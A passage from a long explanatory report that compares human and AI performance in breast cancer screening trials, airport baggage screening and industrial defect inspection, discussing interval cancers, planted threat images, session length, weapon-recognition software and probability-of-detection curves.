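MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. The researchers chose the largest acceptable difference, called the non-inferiority margin, in advance. They would accept AI if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. At the control group's rate, that would allow about one extra interval cancer per 2,800 women, which they thought reasonable given the work saved.

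The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI narrowly passed. The interval also includes 1, so MASAI did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although some news reports suggested it did. There were fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89). An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* took the smaller numbers of invasive, large and aggressive tumours as a sign of earlier detection. But a difference of 14 cancers between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

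The saving in labour is much clearer. In the safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without, or 44.3% fewer with AI. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but at 50 mammograms an hour it would be 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

### More cancers found, but which ones?

The hit rate rose by 6.7 percentage points while the false-alarm rate stayed the same, which looks like a gain in d′ and not merely a laxer criterion. But a screening programme calculates its hit rate from known cancers, which are those found at screening plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises the rate even if interval cancers don't fall. With the AI group's 338 detected cancers and the control group's 93 interval cancers, the hit rate would be 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain would remain without any fall in interval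 cancers.

Doctors knew of about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although randomisation should have given both groups roughly the same number. Some of the difference may be chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and finding those early may help the women. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case finding them (overdiagnosis) led only to needless treatment. Comparing the two groups at their next screening would help separate these explanations. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, the control group's total should then catch up.

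In situ cancers are the main concern for overdiagnosis because some never become dangerous. In the safety analysis, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without, and 184 invasive cancers with AI and 165 without. In the final results, however, the hit rate with AI was higher for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, which makes it less likely that the whole gain is overdiagnosis.

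### How much a score can tell

The safety analysis also shows how unevenly the cancers were spread over Transpara's scores:

| Score | Women | Readers per mammogram | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists read over 30,000 mammograms to find six cancers. Clearing all of these mammograms by software alone would have missed 2.5% of the cancers that screening found, and would also have eliminated about two-thirds of the remaining readings.

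There may have been more than six cancers in that group, though, because the radiologist read these images alone and knew that the software had rated them low risk. Checking this would require knowing how many cancers the two radiologists in the control group found in images with equally low scores. The published results don't include that number because the researchers never ran the control group's images through the software.

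At the other end of the scale, the software flagged 490 women as roughly the riskiest 1%, and the researchers told radiologists to recall all of them except obvious false alarms. The radiologists recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Some of the 301 women they did not recall may also have had cancer, just as some of the alarms that airport screeners dismissed were true. Only the interval cancers among the 301 would show how many.

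### Clearing mammograms without a reader

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes AITIC, a Spanish trial of a clearing filter. Between 2022 and 2024, a team in Córdoba applied two methods to each of 31,301 women's images. In the standard method, two radiologists read every examination independently. In the other, the AI system Transpara cleared the low-risk examinations, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

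The AI method reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, 7.3 per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also recalled 14.8% more women, so it failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls. The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5% (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*), or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

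The AI method probably did discriminate better, rather than just making radiologists readier to recall women. About one in seven of the extra recalls had cancer, much the same as among recalls in general. If the radiologists had only become readier to recall, that share should have been lower, since the clearest cases would already have been recalled. This calculation is rough because the published rates are rounded. The filter also raised the prevalence among the examinations that people still read to about one cancer in 50, which may have made them less cautious about recalling women.

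The increases in cancer detection and recalls came from ordinary mammograms, where the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. In tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image from X-rays taken at several angles, cancer detection and recalls stayed about the same, while the workload fell by 65.5%. A clinic that already uses tomosynthesis might reduce its workload without detecting more cancers or recalling more patients.

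Each woman's images went through both methods, and radiologists in the standard method read even the images that the software had cleared, so the cancers that one method found and the other missed can be counted directly. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara, reports that the AI method missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. The figure of 54 is hard to reconcile with the published detection rates, which imply that the AI method found about 30 more cancers than standard reading, not 43. For 10 of the 11, only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer, so these were probably faint. The 11 may include cancers that the AI-assisted radiologists saw but passed as normal, as well as those that the software cleared.

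A paired comparison does not reveal cancers that both methods missed. Those appear only in follow-up, and AITIC's main outcomes were workload, detection and recalls, not interval cancers. Every woman in AITIC received both methods, so no group was screened with the AI method alone. Even complete follow-up therefore could not compare later cancers between groups, as MASAI's did, or show whether the extra detections did any good. To find that out, researchers would have to randomise women to screening with or without a clearing filter and follow them for at least two years.

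A retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations reached a similar estimate. According to Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, using AI to select the images a radiologist reads could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of screen-detected cancers.

### National programmes in Germany and Denmark

Trials at a few sites with one product may not represent a national programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 12 sites in Germany, 119 radiologists and five makes of mammography machine. It compared screening in which at least one radiologist read the images with AI (260,739 women) with screening in which two radiologists read them without it (201,079 women).

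The software, made by a German company called Vara, tagged 59% of the images in the AI group as normal. It also had a "safety net", which displayed a warning and showed where to look when a radiologist judged an image to be clear but the software rated it highly suspicious. This happened for 2,233 women. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, and 204 turned out to have cancer. The researchers overstate this result when they say that screening would otherwise have missed these 204, because two radiologists read every image and the other one might have caught some of them.

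After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls hardly changed. The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose when to use the software and often used it for the easy cases. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, an increase of about 8%. The researchers tested their method in several ways and it held up, but some of them work for Vara. A randomised trial would not have needed the adjustment. More than half of the adjusted gain consisted of in situ cancers, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern than in Sweden. The published results include no data on interval cancers.

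The German figures also give some indication of how a "normal" tag affects radiologists. Among tagged images, radiologists found one cancer per 7,700 women in the AI group (20 in all) and one per 4,300 in the control group (25 in all). Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged image and 30 seconds on an untagged one without a warning. They may have overlooked cancers because of the tag, much as readers in the laboratory did when software marked nothing. Or they may have moved suspicious-looking images to their usual viewer, which had better tools, and this would have put those images in the control group. With only 45 cancers, the difference could also be due to chance.

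Either way, those readings added little. In a calculation that treated every tagged image as cleared unread, the detection rate was still 16.7% above the control group's, and recalls fell by 15%.

Danish researchers simulated more radical changes on over 249,000 old mammograms, each of which two radiologists had read. RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy* gives the results:

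| What the software does | Change in human readings | Effect on cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the first reader | −48.8% | About the same |
| Replaces the second reader | −48.7% | Hit rate down 1.5% |
| Decides low-risk and high-risk cases by itself, leaving the rest to two readers | −49.7% | Slightly more |

Replacing the first reader gave different results from replacing the second, partly because the radiologists' experience varied. A programme should presumably replace its weaker reader. The third arrangement did best because it used people only where the software was unsure. It also let the software decide on recalls, which gave the software more authority than AITIC's filter had.

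Researchers running a simulation have to assume that people would have decided as they did in the past. They also can't send a woman for tests because the software flagged her, so a cancer that only the software flagged counts only if it was diagnosed later. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports what happened when Danish screening adopted AI. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by a third. These results are better than the simulation would suggest. But the comparison is between an earlier period and a later one, and radiologists, equipment or the women attending may also have changed in between.

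### What do the remaining radiologists add?

All of these comparisons set two human readers against some combination of people and software. In MASAI at least one radiologist read each image, in AITIC two radiologists read about a third of the images, and in the German programme two read all of them. None had a group in which the software alone decided whom to recall. The results therefore show that software can take over much of the reading without reducing the number of cancers found, but not how much the remaining readers contribute, so the team gain is unknown.

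The published MASAI results do not show how much the radiologists' 46,000 readings achieved, because they are compatible with very different levels of accuracy for Transpara by itself. It might have found 80% of the cancers with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, in which case the readings achieved almost nothing. If it would have needed a false-alarm rate of 6% to find that many, the radiologists spared thousands of women a recall.

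Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to an answer. Two radiologists and an AI program each judged the mammograms of 55,581 women independently, and any of the three could flag one. Physician's Weekly gives the number of cancers that resulted from each combination:

| Who flags suspicious mammograms | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
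| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

By these counts, one radiologist adds 15 cancers to the AI's 246, and a second adds eight more. The AI adds 19 to the cancers two radiologists find. An independent second reading by software thus adds more cancers than one by another person, as expected from the theory when partners make different errors.

However, "AI alone" here refers only to the first step. Radiologists then discussed the flagged mammograms and decided which women to recall, so people were still filtering the software's false alarms. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. One reading is that the radiologists in the discussion held the AI's flags to a stricter standard, in which case they may have dismissed some real cancers.

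ScreenTrustCAD also allows a rare estimate of how often radiologists and AI miss the same cancers in real screening. Of the 269 cancers detected, the AI missed 23 and the two radiologists missed 19. If their misses were independent, both should have missed only about two more. But at the interval cancer rate of MASAI's control group, the trial's 55,581 women would have nearly 100 interval cancers. If about 43% of those were visible enough to act on, as in the study of 148 interval cancers, the radiologists and the AI both missed about 40. This is a crude estimate because the populations differ, but shared misses are clearly far more common than they would be if the misses were independent. Adding software finds more cancers, but most of those still missed are hard for both people and software to detect.

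Software has done well by itself in tests on old mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's system with the first of the two British radiologists who had read each of 115,973 mammograms. The software found 54.1% of the cancers and the radiologist 43.7%, with false-alarm rates of 5.7% and 4.8%. That gives a d′ of about 1.7 for the software and 1.5 for the radiologist. (Both hit rates are far below MASAI's, mainly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so counted many cancers that appeared long after the mammogram.)

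An AI system that outperforms one reader may not outperform two readers who discuss the case. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, *ESR Essentials*, cite a review in which AI outperformed radiologists in laboratory tests but only roughly matched how radiologists had performed in real screening. When Google's system ran on live cases at 12 British sites, without affecting anyone's care, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that its threshold had to be changed. In a programme with no human readers, such a shift could alter who gets recalled before anyone noticed.

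Researchers could test how the software performs alone without relying on it alone to screen any woman. In a paired trial like AITIC, they would only need to record what the software alone would have decided in every case, recall each woman whom either method flagged, and then count the interval cancers.

### Losing practice

These trials compared groups of women and did not measure radiologists' skills before and after months of working with AI. If radiologists lose the ability to search without help, the comparison with unaided readers will gradually become less meaningful, because radiologists working without AI will no longer perform as well as those in the trials did.

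The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for some examinations. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

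A drop of six points is large, but this was an observational study and something else may have changed. Critics pointed out that the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in all, so the doctors may have been rushed. In that period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, a lower rate than before they had any AI, which is hard to explain by a loss of skill alone. Either the software was little help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the workload lowered detection both with and without AI.

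Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. Doctors used to waiting for a box on the screen may instead have searched less actively without it, and that habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for some months, testing them all without it, and testing them again after a period of unaided work.

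The risk depends on how the work is divided. In MASAI, the software failed to score the images of 306 women, and radiologists had to read them without its help, so some unaided skill remains necessary even in a programme that uses AI for everyone. Radiologists also looked at each image before seeing any marks, which may help to preserve that skill. Lång and colleagues still warn that good trial results could lead radiologists to rely too much on AI over time.

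### What regulators allow

Regulators already allow some medical software to make decisions without a specialist. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. In 2022 a program called ChestLink received a European certificate to report chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal.

Transpara's approvals are narrower, since neither its FDA clearance nor its European certificate covers reading without a person. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes it, stated in March 2026 that the product is an aid for doctors, who should not base decisions about a patient solely on its analysis. MASAI's arrangement fits within these limits because a radiologist looked at each image and decided, but AITIC's does not. RSNA reported in 2025 that Danish national guidelines also prohibited fully replacing radiologists.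 The Spanish team itself asked for more work on the legal and safety questions before programmes exclude images from human reading.

Britain is also keeping a person for each image. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that the health service had begun recruiting for EDITH, a trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The Xinhua journalist 张 (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that the trial will run at 30 sites and that at least one radiologist will still read each mammogram. If it succeeds, some images may need only one radiologist in future instead of two. EDITH can show whether that one radiologist is needed only if it also records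 what the software would have decided alone.

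## Baggage screening in operation: covert tests and field data

In many airport systems for screening hold baggage (the bags that passengers check in), a bag goes to the aircraft without anyone seeing its image if the software raises no alarm. British breast screening does not yet let software clear mammograms in this way. For cabin bags, a person has mostly continued to check every image.

Airports have no equivalent of interval cancers to reveal missed items, because a passenger who forgot about a knife in a bag may carry it home again. Evidence about real performance therefore comes mainly from covert tests, in which testers try to smuggle weapons through, and from pictures of weapons that screening machines insert into images of ordinary bags.

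### Why machines decide about suitcases

At a checkpoint, a belt carries each cabin bag through an X-ray machine or a computed tomography (CT) scanner, which builds a three-dimensional image. The screener may sit beside the machine or in a separate room, and a colleague searches rejected bags by hand or tests them for traces of explosives. A conveyor takes each checked suitcase to a scanner designed to detect explosives. If the scanner raises an alarm, a screener looks at the image and may send the suitcase for further tests. If there is no alarm, the suitcase goes on to the aircraft.

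The difference comes partly from which bags passengers can reach during the flight. They can reach their cabin bags, as Security World Market's *New technological advancements in luggage screening powered by AI* points out, so a checkpoint has to find guns, knives, axes and much else. In the hold, the main danger is a bomb that goes off by itself.

Machines are also better suited to detecting explosives. Explosives detection systems identify materials, and the European Commission's rules require them to work whatever the shape, position or orientation of the explosive. A knife is ordinary steel, so software has to tell it from a bag's metal frame by its shape. Regulators have had longer to get used to explosives detection. *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, by the scanner manufacturer Smiths Detection, dates the first European standard for hold baggage to 1999, whereas the rules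 for weapon-recognition software date from 2023.

If screeners rely on a machine to clear bags, someone has to check that it still works. In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security tested the screening of checked bags and found failures by both people and machines. *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (Roth, 2015) reports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees screening at US airports, had no process for finding out why its equipment failed a test and could not independently assess whether the explosives detectors in its airports still met the required standard. Screening had not improved since a similar report in 2009, despite more than $550 million of investment.

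### What covert testers got through

The best-known figures on checkpoints come from undercover tests by the same inspector general. According to Vice (2017), US checkpoints failed to stop guns and fake bombs 95% of the time in 2015. Two years later, they failed more than half the time. In *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) report that they asked an anonymous source whether the new failure rate was 80%, and the source said they were "in the ballpark".

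The tests behind these figures covered more than people looking at bags, although the figures are often taken as failure rates for that task. Inspector General Roth told the Senate that his auditors had tested the whole checkpoint at eight airports, that the auditors had no special knowledge or training, and that the failures involved technology, procedures and human error. His later testimony, *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016), describes the 2015 round as a test of the checkpoint and of "Automated Target Recognition Software", which marks suspicious spots on an outline of the passenger's body. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* also links the very high failure rates to body scanners, which look for items under clothing that a person reading X-ray images of bags could not see.

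The inspector general's short public summary of the 2017 round (DHS OIG, 2017) reports weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures but gives no numbers. The apparent drop in the failure rate from 95% to about 80% is therefore weak evidence of improvement, since the testers may have used different weapons and hidden them in different places.

Secrecy also removes the details that would help in choosing between people and machines. A single failure rate combines three ways a tester can get a fake bomb through in a bag. If the scanner raised no alarm, better software might have caught the bomb. If a screener dismissed an alarm, searching the bag automatically after the alarm would have helped. If an officer opened the bag and still found nothing, neither change would have made a difference.

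Such details could help smugglers, and Roth himself called the classification justified. But the people who should correct the failures have not always had those details. The GAO, Congress's audit office, left the results of the TSA's own covert tests out of the public version of a 2019 report. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts* says the report found that a process the TSA set up in 2015 to deal with weaknesses had not yet resolved any of them.

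CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 on the latest known round of covert tests, in which the inspector general again sent testers through checkpoints. The final report was issued on 1 November 2025. The investigators asked whether screening technology could find threats in footwear well enough to let passengers keep their shoes on, as a 2025 policy allows. The department classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited it to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. By March the TSA had still not given the required response. The public information suggests a possible gap in body screening but does not cover how well screeners or machines search bags.

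### Planted images

Planting pictures of weapons, called threat image projection, measures how well screeners read images much more directly. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately reports whether it was a planted picture. If so, the screener looks at the bag again with the picture removed; otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of these records from a European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. They compared the records with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people carried real forbidden items in their bags. Most of the tests used bombs. The machines had no automatic explosives detection, so the screeners worked unaided.

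Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and, by the later part of the study, around 90% of the planted weapons. A screener who catches 90% of planted weapons will therefore probably catch a smaller share of real ones. Some planted images look artificial (about a third, according to screeners at one airport), and they can also become familiar. Each of the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 pictures, with four views of each item, and the average screener saw 345 planted images every half-year. At that rate, a screener would see each item more than once a year.

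Still, planted-image scores did predict covert-test results. Each increase of one standard deviation in a screener's score raised the odds of passing a covert test by nearly half. The scores are less useful for judging individuals. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. Decisions with consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining, need a reliability of at least 0.8. By the last half-year, reaching 0.8 took 324 images per screener because so many screeners scored near the top of the scale, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. European rules nevertheless require extra training for anyone who scores below a threshold.

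The 79% looks very different from the US failure rates, but the difficulty of a covert test can account for a gap of that size. By Buser and colleagues' model, an average screener at one kind of checkpoint would find about 82% of guns in the simplest tests and 35% in the most complex. Even this comparison is uncertain. The airport's staff reviewed the difficulty of each test after they knew the result, so they may have rated some tests as hard because the screener had failed them. Someone who wanted to defend or attack a security service could get almost any failure rate by choosing the hiding places. (In Britain, the government keeps some control over the planted pictures: the Department for Transport's *Aviation security screening approved equipment list* says that it defines the libraries.)

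Planted images should also reduce the low-prevalence effect, though nobody has measured by how much at an airport. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, they appeared in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a screener who sees six images a minute would see three or four planted weapons in 20 minutes, compared with perhaps one real bomb in a career. This rate probably leaves much of the effect in place, since laboratory volunteers are still very reluctant to report a target at similar rates, and the probes that helped Becker and colleagues' students were far more frequent. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes an older simulation of camera surveillance in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent.

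An airport could measure the benefit by running covert tests during periods with and without planted images. It could also check whether screeners who see weapons only as planted images start to assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it has planted nothing there. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly because they remind screeners that a weapon can be real.

### Twenty minutes or an hour?

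European rules limit continuous inspection of X-ray images to 20 minutes, after which a screener takes a ten-minute break or changes to another task. The limit apparently comes from laboratory studies of vigilance, in which detection often falls after about 15 minutes, rather than from research on baggage. Researchers can use planted images to test whether the same decline happens at work.

Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, used an airport's records of sessions lasting up to 30 minutes. Screeners who saw few images a minute detected a steady share of planted weapons throughout. Among those who saw more than 5.4 images a minute, the share detected fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so the share missed more than doubled, from 6% to 13%.

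Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, varied session length for four months among screeners at an international airport, who worked in a quiet room away from the passengers. One randomly chosen group could inspect images for up to 60 minutes per session, and the other kept to about 20. The researchers analysed the 41 screeners who completed at least eight sessions and who together inspected more than 436,000 images.

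| | Up to 60 minutes allowed | About 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 22 | 19 |
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Planted weapons found | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

None of the differences in the last three rows was statistically significant, but with so few screeners, a true loss of four percentage points in hit rate could have gone undetected. Within the long sessions, the hit rate declined over time only when screeners had many images to inspect per minute. At every workload, screeners became slightly quicker and sent slightly fewer bags for search as time went on.

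This pattern fits hurrying to save effort better than it fits boredom, because the decline was worst when screeners had the most to do, whereas boredom should have the greatest effect when there is little to do. The decline could also reflect a stricter criterion for rejecting bags, since both hits and rejected bags declined. Buser and colleagues couldn't confirm this because their records do not separate false alarms from bags correctly rejected for containing water bottles or other forbidden items.

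The study is weaker evidence for hour-long sessions than its design suggests, because screeners in the long-session group could stop when they felt tired. Data from the later minutes therefore came disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue. On average, screeners in this group said that continuing became difficult after 39 minutes and that about 32 minutes was ideal. Buser and colleagues suggest allowing 30 or 40 minutes if other airports get the same results. That seems reasonable for a quiet room, but sessions of this length should also be tested at noisy checkpoints.

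The two studies also differ on what counts as a heavy workload. The published totals work out to an average of about seven images a minute for the long-session group, well above the 5.4 at which Meuter and Lacherez found a decline. The images, machines and staff differed between the airports, so a regulator could not simply adopt either number as a rule.

Something like the laboratory's vigilance decrement does appear at work, but it is small and mostly limited to busy periods. In the four-month study, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rate as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined. An airport would therefore probably gain more from choosing and training its screeners well than from strictly enforcing the 20-minute limit. Software that clears some of the images could also help by slowing the pace, unless the airport then employs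 fewer screeners.

### Software that recognises weapons

The European Commission's rules, which let approved software analyse images in a screener's place, treat explosives alarms and weapon alarms differently. After an explosives alarm, staff must screen the bag again by another method, so a screener can't dismiss the alarm by looking at the image. Scanners installed before July 2023 and used without weapon-recognition software are exempt from this requirement. The requirement is close to what researchers recommended after finding that screeners dismissed many true alarms. After a weapon alarm, the screener only has to be satisfied that the bag holds nothing forbidden, which seems to allow the screener to dismiss the alarm by looking at the image.

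The law defines three standards for the software but leaves the performance requirements to a separate decision. The two products on ECAC's public list, from SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, are both approved at Standard 1. Each approval covers particular software versions, scanner models and types of tray. Such specific approval makes sense because a detector's performance can change a lot with a new scanner, but it also makes the software harder to update. The choice of products is still small. ECAC's list of weapon-recognition software is two pages long, compared with 32 pages for explosives detectors for cabin bags.

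National authorities can also approve products. Passenger Terminal Today reports that Dutch authorities tested one against the European standard and their own extra requirements. In January 2026, Frankfurt Airport began using such software on more than 50 CT scanners across all its terminals, after national certification. Future Travel Experience's *Fraport deploys intelligent AI-powered technology for monitoring at aviation security checkpoints* (2026) describes it as support for staff, who make the final decisions about the items it finds. Staff could have this role whether they view every image or only the flagged ones.

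The makers are clearer about wanting alarm-only screening. In a company announcement carried by AAP, SeeTrue says its software, combined with approved explosives detection, allows an "Image on Alarm Only" mode, similar to the screening in Smiths Detection's approval.

CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) surveyed ten makers of detection software. Those that gave figures reported hit rates above 80% for almost all kinds of item, often above 90%, with slightly better results for guns than for knives. The false-alarm rates they reported ranged from almost zero to 10% and averaged less than 5%. Each maker used its own set of items, so the figures are not comparable, and a company has little reason to choose difficult ones. Huang and colleagues' detector had a far higher false-alarm rate on real airport bags, though its targets were mainly power banks and lighters.

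Newer products may be better, but outsiders still have trouble checking this. *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems*, published by the EU Global Threats programme in March 2026, reported that makers' claims had been difficult to verify independently and that a shortage of training images was holding the technology back.

Both approved European products run on CT scanners, which the United States is still buying. The TSA plans to spend over $1.2 billion on buying and maintaining them for its checkpoints, according to HSToday's *DHS Did Not Effectively Oversee TSA's Acquisition of Computed Tomography Systems*. The inspector general warned that over $700 million of future spending could go on systems that never fully meet the agency's needs.

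Schlosser (2026), in *Airline security in the cloud*, reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has co-developed a system that analyses checked bags during flights to the United States, letting the travellers skip queues at a layover. The analysis comes too late to protect that flight, so its security value must lie in what happens after landing. But it avoids the time pressure of a checkpoint, and with several hours available, slower software or a second person could examine a doubtful image.

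### Taking people off most images

One argument for alarm-only viewing in cabin screening is that it reduces the workload. If the software wrongly flags 5% of harmless bags, people would see about 500 images for every 10,000 bags, plus any explosives alarms. A Smiths Detection manager quoted in Airport Industry-News' *Smiths Detection achieves certification for AI-driven baggage screening solution* says this lets officers concentrate where it matters most. He is selling the product, but field data showing that screeners miss more when they have to hurry give his claim some support.

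Software is also more consistent than a workforce whose members differ as much as Buser and colleagues' screeners did. A certifier can run thousands of stored images through the software before an airport installs it, which is not possible with a future shift of screeners. The same version will then give the same answers as long as the images stay the same.

Alarm-only viewing could make planted images more useful. For one image in ten to contain a weapon, an airport where screeners view all 10,000 bags would have to add about 1,100 planted images. If screeners viewed only the 500 bags that the software flagged, the airport would need about 56. The planted images would make screeners less likely to treat every alarm as false, but would not help them find weapons that the software failed to flag.

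Those unflagged weapons are the main argument against it. The EU Global Threats programme reports that police and customs officers are seizing more gun parts relative to complete guns. Smugglers may split the parts between several bags. Guns made with 3D printers or from carbon-filled plastic and aluminium look different and have different densities in an X-ray image. CASRA found that software makers need hundreds or thousands of images to train a detector on a new kind of item. The new version then needs approval. An airport can show its screeners a picture of a new weapon the same morning, though they may still miss it because people often miss rare or unfamiliar targets.

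Detectors also do worse when items are deliberately hidden, as every one did in Cani and colleagues' tests. According to CASRA, CT reduces the problems caused by overlap and awkward angles, though its images have lower resolution. Many products also raise an alarm when part of a bag is too dense to see through. This makes it harder to hide a weapon behind metal but also causes false alarms on dense, harmless objects.

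An airport could keep some protection by sending screeners a random sample of the images that the software clears. A 5% sample would roughly double the number of images they see, from 500 to nearly 1,000 per 10,000 bags, and would give them at most a one-in-20 chance of seeing any particular weapon that the software had cleared. The sample would therefore be poor protection against a single attacker, but more useful for discovering that the software regularly misses some common item. It would also give screeners practice on images without a frame to guide them.

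Checking that the system still works may be the hardest part. When people view every image, planted weapons continuously measure the checkpoint's weakest step. If people see only alarms, planted weapons measure whether they accept what the software has marked, but not how many weapons it missed. Measuring those misses would require covert tests, which are few. At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, about 30 a year involved knives. If software flagged 28 of 31 such knives, its true hit rate could be from about 75% to 97%, so a moderate decline after an update could go unnoticed for years. Tests on stored images would reveal the decline sooner, but only for the knives and hiding places included in those images.

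## Inspection of railway track, structures and manufactured parts

A crack in a bridge stays where it is and usually grows, so an inspector who misses it this year may find it next year. A baggage screener who misses a knife has no second chance, because the bag leaves and nobody looks again. Engineers rely on repeated chances to find a crack when they decide how often to inspect. The dispute over American railway track is about how many of an inspector's visits a machine can replace.

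### How reliably people find defects

In 2012, Judi See of Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, reviewed the research on industrial inspection and found that inspectors typically miss 20% to 30% of defects. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), she had 82 inspectors from the nuclear weapons programme check 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 1.4. Their criterion for rejecting a part was lax, which makes sense when a defective part could end up in a weapon. But if one part in 100 were defective, only about one in 42 rejected parts would be defective. Using inspectors' confidence ratings to choose parts for another inspection did little to improve accuracy.

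A single hit rate hides how much depends on the size of the defect. Engineers therefore use a probability-of-detection (POD) curve, which gives the hit rate for each size. To draw one, researchers have inspectors examine many cracks of known length and fit a curve to the results. A simple form is

POD(*a*) = 1 / (1 + (*a*₅₀ / *a*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

where *a* is the length of the crack, *a*₅₀ is the length that inspectors find half the time, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose *a*₅₀ is 2 mm and *k* is 2. For a 4 mm crack, the POD is 1 / (1 + ¼), or 80%, so four inspections in five would find it. The same curve gives 20% for a 1 mm crack and 90% for a 6 mm one. It doesn't include false alarms, so an inspector could improve the curve just by reporting more scratches as cracks.

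Inspectors differ a great deal. In a 1996 study for the Federal Aviation Administration, Floyd Spencer of Sandia had 12 airline inspectors look for cracks growing from under rivet heads. The crack length an inspector would find nine times in ten was between about 4 and 9 mm for 11 of them, but 23 mm for the twelfth. Bridge inspectors did worse in a 2001 study for the Federal Highway Administration, in which Moore and colleagues had 49 of them examine the same bridges. The study concluded that close-up visual inspections were unlikely to find the defects they were meant to find, such as cracks in welds.

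The curve also shows how less frequent inspection raises the chance of missing a crack. Suppose inspectors check a part when a growing crack in it measures 2, 4 and 6 mm, and they miss the crack 50%, 20% and 10% of the time at those sizes. If the misses are independent, all three inspections miss it 1% of the time (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1). Without the 4 mm inspection, the crack is missed 5% of the time, and with only the 4 mm inspection, it is missed 20% of the time. The real benefit of repeated inspections is probably smaller, because people tend to miss the same faint targets again.

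### What a geometry car measures

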